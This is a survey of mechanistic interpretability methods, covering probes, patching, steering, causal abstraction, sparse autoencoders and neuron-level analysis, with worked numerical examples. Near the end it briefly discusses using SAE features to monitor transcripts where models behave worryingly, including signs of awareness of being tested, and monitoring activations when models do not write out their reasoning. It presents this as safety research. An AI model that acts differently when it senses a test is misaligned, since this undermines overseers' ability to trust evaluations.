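Even if all models learned about the same world, their representations would not all be identical. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour. Koepke and colleagues prefer the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, such as a bat's world of echoes, and that these worlds only partly overlap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data, but argues that this would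 not show that there is a single underlying reality.

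## What can be read from activations, and does the model use it?

A linear probe is a regression whose inputs are a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on texts for which they know some quantity y, such as the year a text describes, and record the activation vector h at one layer and token position. They then fit

ŷ = b + w · h

For a yes-or-no property, researchers fit a logistic regression instead. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the property well on new texts, the activations contain information about it that a weighted sum can extract.

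In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) built probes for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They had GPT-4.1-mini complete open-ended text openings, with and without expressing the concept. They then fitted the probes to the activations these texts produced in four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. The probes' median accuracy was 93.8%.

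### The problems of regression

One of those models, Gemma-2-9B, has activations of 3,584 numbers, and researchers often have fewer labelled texts than that. A straight line can divide three points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. In the same way, a linear probe with 3,584 inputs can almost always fit any labels on up to 3,585 texts, even labels from coin tosses. High accuracy on a training set this small is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labelled property.

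Correlated variables are a problem too. If texts that express trust tend to be friendly, a probe for trust may detect friendliness, just as the coefficient for floor area reflects the number of rooms when the researcher omits that variable. The entries of h are also correlated, so w may not point in the direction in which the model stores the property, as in the example of cats and happiness.

A probe can also look for a structure. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning tested whether activations contain a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys on the table belong to Ann", "keys" is one link from "belong", although three words separate them. "Table" is two links away, although it stands right next to "belong". Their structural probe learns a matrix B such that, for words i and j,

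‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

Squared distances suit trees because they can count the links between two words. Suppose that each link has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and that a word's vector is the sum of the links between it and the top of the tree. The vectors of two words then differ only by the links on the path between them, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is the number of those links. The probe recovered trees from ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time, much better than from simpler baselines. But B contains many adjustable numbers, so the probe may have learned to work out syntax that the model had not.

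### What the safeguards rule out

If a probe does well on new texts, it has not merely fitted noise in its training texts. But new texts mostly reuse words from the training texts, so a probe for parts of speech could do well by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, using the activations only to identify the word.

Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this, also in 2019. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language connects "dog" with its random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe and a small neural network both identify parts of speech 97% of the time, but get 70% and 93% on the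 control task. Their selectivities are 27 and 4 points. The neural network could have memorised nearly all of its answers, so its 97% is much weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's.

Testing a probe on held-out categories is stricter. A researcher might train a probe to detect true statements using sentences about cities, then test it on sentences about animals. A probe that had learned a list of city facts, or a quirk in how the city sentences were worded, would fail. Berdnikov and Liokumovich similarly predicted each star's position with a regression fitted to the other objects.

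None of this helps against a correlation that holds in every category. True statements are probably more familiar than false ones, whether they are about cities or animals, so a probe for truth may be detecting familiarity instead. To rule that out, the test has to include obscure truths and popular misconceptions.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. To test the second condition, researchers have to change the activations.

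### Three interventions on one prompt

Given the text "The Colosseum is in", a language model should predict "Rome". Suppose we suspect that some middle layer's activation at the end of the word "Colosseum" encodes the city.

Ablation removes something from the computation. We could set the whole activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. If we suspect a particular direction v, with length 1, we can remove only that:

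h ← h − (v · h)v

If "Rome" becomes much less probable, the answer depended on what we removed, but that may not have been the city. Removing the information that the text is in English might lower the probability just as much, so we should also check whether the model still completes unrelated prompts normally. If the answer does not change, the model can answer this prompt without that direction, though it may still use the direction when it is available.

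Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the Colosseum prompt. In our case the steps are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation at the end of the landmark's name.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but put the stored activation in place of the one at the end of "Colosseum".
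3. Let the remaining layers run and compare the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris".

If the model now answers "Paris", information that distinguishes the two landmarks passes through this point, and later layers use it. That information could still be the landmark's identity rather than its city. We could test this by patching the same activation into "The Colosseum was completed in the year". If the answer changes to 1889, the activation carried more than the city. Patching at the last token of the last layer always works because the activation there fully determines the output, so success there isn't evidence that the model uses a representation of the city.

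Researchers often measure how much of the original answer a patch restores. They run a corrupted prompt, restore one activation from the clean prompt, and calculate

(log p_patched − log p_corrupted) / (log p_clean − log p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of the right answer. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.8 after the Colosseum prompt, 0.01 after the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0.4 after patching, the patch has restored 84%, although the probability is only half of what it was.

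Steering adds a vector:

h ← h + αv

Here v might be the average activation for landmarks in Paris minus the average for landmarks in Rome, and α sets the strength. If adding αv makes the model answer "Paris", we can use v to control the answer, but the model may not normally rely on v. Adding any large vector can change an answer, so we should compare the result with that of adding random vectors of the same length.

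A preliminary result in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why such tests are necessary. When a model answered "What is the color of grass?", two of its features for green were active. Similar texts activated both features, and both made similar words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. Suppressing that second feature did change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?", from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on the question.

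### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching from single pieces of information to entire algorithms. Suppose we think a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable for whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but use the carry from 18 + 11, we get 81 instead of 91. A model that implements this algorithm should also output 81 for 27 + 64 when we replace the part of its activation that holds the carry with the same part from its run on 18 + 11.

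An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that replacing a variable's value with its value from another input always has the same result as making the matching replacement in the network. Researchers test this on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network, after the replacement, gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

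The difficulty is finding the right part of the network. Networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so swapping individual neurons rarely works. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction v (or several) to swap instead:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v

The base is the input we change, here 27 + 64, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. Gradient descent adjusts v until the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions. A probe's direction, by contrast, is trained only to predict a label.

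Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. Earlier work had found no group of neurons that represented whether the first pair matched. Rotating the activations revealed this variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes patching, steering and several other methods in the same terms.

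### When reading and use come apart

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and use over the course of training. The study covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, each at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000, on four families of simple tasks. In each case Xun trained a logistic probe for the target variable and measured how well the model's own logits indicated the right answer. Xun then steered along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random directions:

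z = (effect − mean random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

In every model, the probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 98% of the time from training step 1,000 onwards. By the same measure, the largest model's own answers started at 52%, barely better than guessing, and reached 91% only at the end of training.

Steering had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, and chance alone would put about two outside that range. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 steps and were negative, meaning that steering towards the answer made it less likely. The only positive exception was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000.

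The early success of the probes may not mean much, because the tasks are simple contrasts between answer formats and a probe may need only to detect wording already in the prompt. The steering test could also have missed small effects. The largest effect of a push of length 1 was 0.016 logits, which changes the odds of an answer by less than 2%, but in the two largest models a random push typically had about twice that effect. A repetition with two OLMo-2 models gave weaker evidence in the same direction.

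Shafran and Geva offer an explanation for such failures. Let q be the total probability of words that express a concept. For a small push, the change in q is approximately the product of three quantities:

- capacity, or how much the push changes the logits at all
- responsiveness, which is √(q(1 − q))
- alignment, or how closely the changes in the logits match the concept's words

Responsiveness is 0.46 when q is 0.3 but 0.03 when q is 0.001, so the same push has much less effect. In tests on ordinary web text, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. Low alignment could reverse the effect. Xun measured logits, so low responsiveness cannot explain those results, but low capacity or poor alignment could.

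Most directions have little capacity to change the output. In the four models, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions at a time, roughly 1% of the width of the residual stream. The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the text. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two texts were almost perpendicular.

The cat example shows another reason why an accurate probe can work badly for steering. Adding the cat probe, (1, −0.75), to an activation raises the cat value by 1.56, but it also lowers the happiness value by 0.94. This drop comes from the −0.75, which makes the probe accurate by cancelling the contribution of happiness to its output.

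Shafran and Geva then restricted their probes to the directions the output is most sensitive to. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. This score combines how well the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is. Much of what an ordinary probe reads therefore lies in directions that have little effect on the output.

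Other readable structure does affect the output. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked it for the word each one described. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it got 88% right. They found a subspace in which the arrangement of the concepts stayed nearly the same from the middle layers almost to the last, and intervened on it in four ways.

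When they replaced the description in the prompt with a wrong one and restored only this subspace from the original run, they recovered 98% of the lost log-probability at the best layer. When they corrupted the worked examples instead, they recovered 88–91%. Keeping the subspace and deleting everything else left performance nearly unchanged in most layers. Deleting the subspace reduced the correct word's probability to less than 37% of its original value in the worst layers, but the model did not fail completely. They also took the difference between two concepts in one prompt, rotated it to fit another prompt with different examples, and used it to shift the answer there from one concept to the other.

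Xu and colleagues compared their subspace with random subspaces that had the same number of dimensions but probably contained much less of the variation between concepts. Their method tends to select directions with a lot of variation, so restoring their subspace may come close to restoring the whole activation. The transfer between prompts is better evidence, because it depends on how the concepts are arranged.

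The two studies do not contradict each other. Xun shifted activations along a single direction, taken from a probe trained to read information from them. Xu and colleagues replaced the contents of a whole subspace with values from real runs, in a much larger and fully trained model.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce activations that never occur naturally. If a model represents the months on a circle, their average is the centre, which corresponds to no month. An ablation that replaces the month's representation with this average gives the later layers an input unlike those in training, so we may learn little about normal operation from their output. Patching uses values from real prompts, but patching only part of an activation can still create an unnatural combination, such as one that partly represents the Colosseum and partly the Eiffel Tower.

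Strong steering has the same weakness. When Shafran and Geva's interventions kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the probability they added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, stronger interventions promoted less likely tokens, but the text deteriorated.

Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance. Suppose two attention heads can each add 3 to the logit of "Rome", but the second does so only when the first has not. Removing either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, and only removing both shows that the model depends on them. This kind of compensation may partly explain why Llama performed fairly well without Xu and colleagues' subspace.

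Makelov and colleagues identified a less obvious problem, in which patching a direction changes the output although the model does not use it. Suppose that part of an activation has two coordinates, x and y. The first is 1 for the Colosseum and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, because each unit of y raises the logit of "Rome" by 1, but y is 0 for both landmarks. The model gets its answer from somewhere else. We now patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt:

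| What we patch | (x, y) afterwards | Change in the logit of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| x only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Along the diagonal, the Colosseum has a value of 0.71 and the Eiffel Tower −0.71. Replacing the Colosseum's value with the Eiffel Tower's subtracts 1 from both of its coordinates. The difference in x, which has no effect on the output, has now changed y, which does affect it. A search for directions that change the output may well find this diagonal, and we would wrongly conclude that the model stores the city there.

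Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, and Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers. They argued, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. For example, a model might store happiness along (0.6, 0.8) while a later layer reads only the second coordinate. That layer ignores the first coordinate, but it is still part of how the model stores happiness. This seems right, but we can tell the two cases apart. Patching the second coordinate alone would work for happiness, because that coordinate varies with the input, whereas patching y alone has no effect in the table.

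### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restriction on the transformation, the method can match almost any algorithm to almost any network that solves the same task.

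The theorem's conditions are mild for a language model. Different inputs must always produce different activations, each possible output must be reachable from some activation at every layer, and the network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. The possible inputs must also be countable, as texts are.

The proof uses the fact that if every input produces a unique activation, a complicated enough transformation can identify the input from the activation and determine the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the transformation itself can compute the algorithm's answer and set an activation that makes the network output it.

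Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested for had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the transformation, they could align this algorithm with Pythia models too small to learn the task, and even with untrained ones. When they used rotations instead on a model with 410 million weights, the alignment's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training.

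Flexible probes have the same problem. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a model stores in a curved form, but if they allow any transformation, they can find variables that are not there. The theorem shows only that such a transformation exists. It does not guarantee that one learned from some examples will work on others, and Sutter and colleagues' transformation failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training.

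Geiger, Harding and Icard base their reply on this point. They compare the theorem with an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost anything implements almost any program. They accept the conclusion, because even a contrived transformation gives real control over the network. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. For example, if a general rule explains how a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in the same respect, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows.

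Huang and colleagues studied language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables found with linear methods helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A contrived transformation would probably not help much with such predictions.

However, restricting the search to linear transformations does not fully solve the problem. Sutter and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which verbs are singular after masculine subjects ("the man next to the counter is") and plural after feminine ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). Their search was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, as it could also stretch and skew two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, it found a direction that seemed to implement the rule. When they replaced the value along this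 direction in a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman, plural verbs became more likely.

In their explanation, one direction distinguishes men from women, another controls the verb's number, and the linear transformation connects them. They call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the diagonal in the table, but here the model may use both directions for different purposes. They prove that such features exist whenever the two directions separate the cases clearly enough. Under stricter conditions, this holds even for pure rotations.

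The carry in two-digit addition also seems to be a parasite feature. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of such sums right, and a benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable in the model's method. Searches using rotations did not find it, but the more flexible search did. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions found by that search, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. About 45% of pairs of final digits require a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. The researchers note that other components may have compensated. But they could also use the same signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would make no sense if it were a real carry. In Feucht and colleagues' account of the same model, neurons combine angles for the whole sum, which does not require a carry.

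Both parasite features worked on examples that Sutter and colleagues had held out from training, so the generalisation that Geiger, Harding and Icard ask for has to go beyond new examples of the same kind. Another clue is that, for both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, a single direction could both separate "key" from "keys" and change "is" to "are".

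## Can activations be taken apart without deciding in advance what to look for?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought of and labelled. To find properties nobody expected, some methods split a model's activations or weights into parts first, and researchers work out afterwards what each part does. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

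An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. It rests on the idea behind superposition, that an activation h is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and training tries to recover the list. The encoder turns h into feature values, usually many more of them than h has numbers:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction dᵢ, which has length 1, and adds up the results:

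ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

This loss uses no labels. Its first term is the reconstruction error, and its second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active feature. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, and that the dictionary contains directions for cats, (1, 0), dogs, (0, 1), and happiness, (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 2 × happiness and 1.2 × cat + 1.6 × dog. Both descriptions are exact, so their training loss differs only in the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 for the first and 0.28 for the second, so training favours the description with one feature.

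The encoder has to find this description in a single step. Here is one that does:

| Activation | Cat: ReLU(x − 3y/4) | Dog: ReLU(y − 4x/3) | Happiness: ReLU(2.5x + 2.5y − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This recovers three features from two numbers, but only when they occur one at a time. A text about a happy cat has the activation (3.2, 1.6), and the encoder gives happiness a value of 7 instead of 2. Real activations have many more dimensions, but SAEs, like superposition, still work only when few features are active at once.

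The penalty also makes SAEs of this kind underestimate feature values. If the encoder gave happiness a value of 1.95 instead of 2, the error would rise to 0.0025 and the penalty would fall to 0.195, so the total would be slightly lower. Newer designs avoid this problem. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values, while JumpReLU SAEs set values below a threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

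Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and usually ask a language model what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. This tests only what activates the feature, so researchers also look at which tokens its direction makes more likely, and steer the model with it. Even then, a label can mislead. The two features for green matched on both counts, but only one affected the answer about the color of grass.

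### Tracing a computation

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. It can then replace the MLP with readable steps of the form "if this feature is present, add that direction".

An attribution graph links these steps for one prompt. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. Since the residual stream is a running sum, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t at the same position is then a product:

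zₛ (dₛ · eₜ)

where eₜ is the row of the encoder that detects t. If a "Texas" feature has a value of 3 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder row for "say Austin", it adds 1.5 to the input of "say Austin". Effects that pass between positions also include the fixed attention weights. The graph keeps only the features and links that matter most for the answer.

In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" more directly. To check the path through Texas in the original model, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California,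 and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the successes. Understanding the circuits also takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research.

### Missing pieces and unstable features

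A graph built from transcoders describes the original model only as well as the transcoders reproduce it. Whatever they miss appears in the graph as error terms that nobody can label. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the best SAEs of the time left out. Replacing a model's residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

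Papers had made this loss look small by reporting it on a linear scale. A half-unit rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In reply, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed but noted that loss is difficult to convert into compute, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that similarly behaving SAEs may not learn the same features. In the same way, regressions with collinear predictors can predict equally well with quite different coefficients.

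The researcher must also choose the size of the dictionary. A small one may have a single feature for cats where a larger one has a feature for each breed, which is called feature splitting. Features can also have gaps. Suppose one feature detects words beginning with A and another detects "apple". If their directions are perpendicular and both have a value of 1, each "apple" adds 2λ to the penalty. A single direction that combines the two would add only 1.41λ, so training tends to produce a feature for words beginning with A, except "apple". This is called absorption. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce it by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each to reconstruct the activations by itself, so that general features keep covering the specific cases.

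Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that no dictionary size gives the true list of features. Larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones miss entirely, and a feature can be a mixture. The researchers split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany".

Even a feature with a clear label may be weak evidence of what a model learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

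A random network still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can easily find a feature that is active on the word "dog", because that structure is already in the text. The obvious remedy, as with control tasks for probes, is to train an SAE on a randomised copy of the model as well and see which kinds of feature appear only in the trained model.

### Circles cut into tiles

SAEs represent each feature as a single direction, but the months lie on a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred at zero, a dictionary could cover it with four directions, east, north, west and south. A month 30° from east would then be 0.87 × east + 0.5 × north, with a penalty of 1.37λ. With a separate direction for each month, the penalty is only λ. A point halfway between two neighbouring months needs both of their directions, but the penalty is still only about 1.04λ. The penalty therefore favours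 12 separate month features, none of which shows that the months form a circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use "tiling" to mean that each region of a shape has its own direction, and "capture" to mean that one small group of features represents the whole shape. In practice they found a mixture of the two, with redundant features along different stretches of a curve.

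Bhalla and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made by adding together points from known shapes in 128 dimensions. An SAE with 512 features came closest to capturing the shapes when it could use about four features at a time. With fewer, it split the shapes among unrelated features, and with more, it used many redundant ones. They could still recover the shapes by finding groups of features that were active together more or less often than chance would predict. Comparing the features' directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find the circle of weekdays, may not be enough.

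Bhalla and colleagues use the same geometry to defend SAEs against some of the criticism. Two training runs can divide the same circle into features at different places, and both divisions can be correct, which would explain some of the instability. Steering with only one of these features fails because it pushes the activation off the circle. This is a reasonable defence of the dictionary as a whole, but it means giving up the idea that a single feature is a unit of the model's computation. It also applies only to features that belong to such shapes, and nobody knows how many of the features that differ between runs do.

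### Practical uses

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and gave SAE research a lower priority. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Classifiers built from a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar kinds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) cites other comparisons in which methods trained on labelled examples beat SAEs.

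Those comparisons favour probes to some extent, because the researchers already knew what to look for and had examples of it. Anthropic researchers wrote in June 2026 that SAEs had become valuable for investigating transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly. Active features can suggest an explanation that nobody had proposed, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Researchers can then use those features as probes on other transcripts.

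The same researchers describe two difficulties: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words. They therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, a model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

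In 77% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the turn-averaged features described a turn more completely than ordinary features did. The turn-averaged features were worse for picking the right turn out of ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often reflect specific words.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing main goal of decomposing models completely. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes monitoring their activations more urgent. The team changed its priorities without finding that decomposition is impossible.

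### Back to single neurons

Using an SAE means training a second network and trusting its approximation of the model's activations. The model's own neurons need no such approximation, but researchers had largely stopped using them as units of analysis because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored how interpretable neurons in a small one-layer model were, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

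Arora and colleagues reopened the question by comparing circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured m, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the difference when every neuron is set to its average, and m_circuit is the difference when every neuron outside the circuit is. If the whole model gives 4, the empty circuit 0 and the chosen circuit 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. A good circuit should also be complete, so that setting its own neurons to their averages destroys the preference for the right verb.

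About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making these circuits as sparse as the SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which already mix the "down" vectors of many neurons. Using the neurons before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference in size from SAE circuits. The sentences follow simple templates, though, and the attention heads keep running normally in these tests, so 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in Llama and found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state and can be used to change the answer.

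In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for confusing neurons. Cammarata's team audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that about 90% had one main function and about 7% had two related ones, while 2–4% were not yet understood.

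Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied much of the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that start with one pattern and come to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Whether such a neuron detects one thing or two is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on these judgements.

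*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

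inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million weights | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| 27 billion weights | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The original figure of 7.8% left out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These figures do not contradict the claim that each neuron has a clear function, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. Even if the claim is true, 286,000 neurons per token would be far too many to read.

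### Was superposition overstated?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so one that stood for two unrelated concepts would probably add a mixture of both whenever it fired. The study found such mixtures in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

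One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to examine a neuron's output as well as when it fires. The neuron fires in two seemingly unrelated texts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases its output adds "John", a name that the automatic description of when it fires does not mention. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which expresses an activation in words, so they could have missed contributions that no single word expresses.

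*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated features without any superposition. If a model stores one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71) across two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though two dimensions have room for both. So neurons that respond to unrelated features are not good evidence that a model has run out of dimensions, though neurons that each respond to a single feature are good evidence that it has not packed extra features into them.

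A lack of superposition in MLP neurons is not evidence that the residual stream lacks it too. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has much more need for compression. The sizes of Llama-3.1-8B support this, since its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If even a tenth of them write a feature of their own, the stream has to hold about 46,000 features, but at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular. Unless most neurons write combinations of a few thousand shared features, finding less superposition in the neurons strengthens the case for superposition in the stream.

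"Overstated" therefore seems right for MLP neurons, at least in recent models, but this doesn't show that the original idea was wrong. Older networks may also differ, since *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, better than its neurons did.

A readable neuron may still explain little by itself. The neurons Llama uses for addition, for example, calculate an angle only as a group. In practice, though, neurons seem roughly competitive with trained tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using the neurons' descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually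 worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

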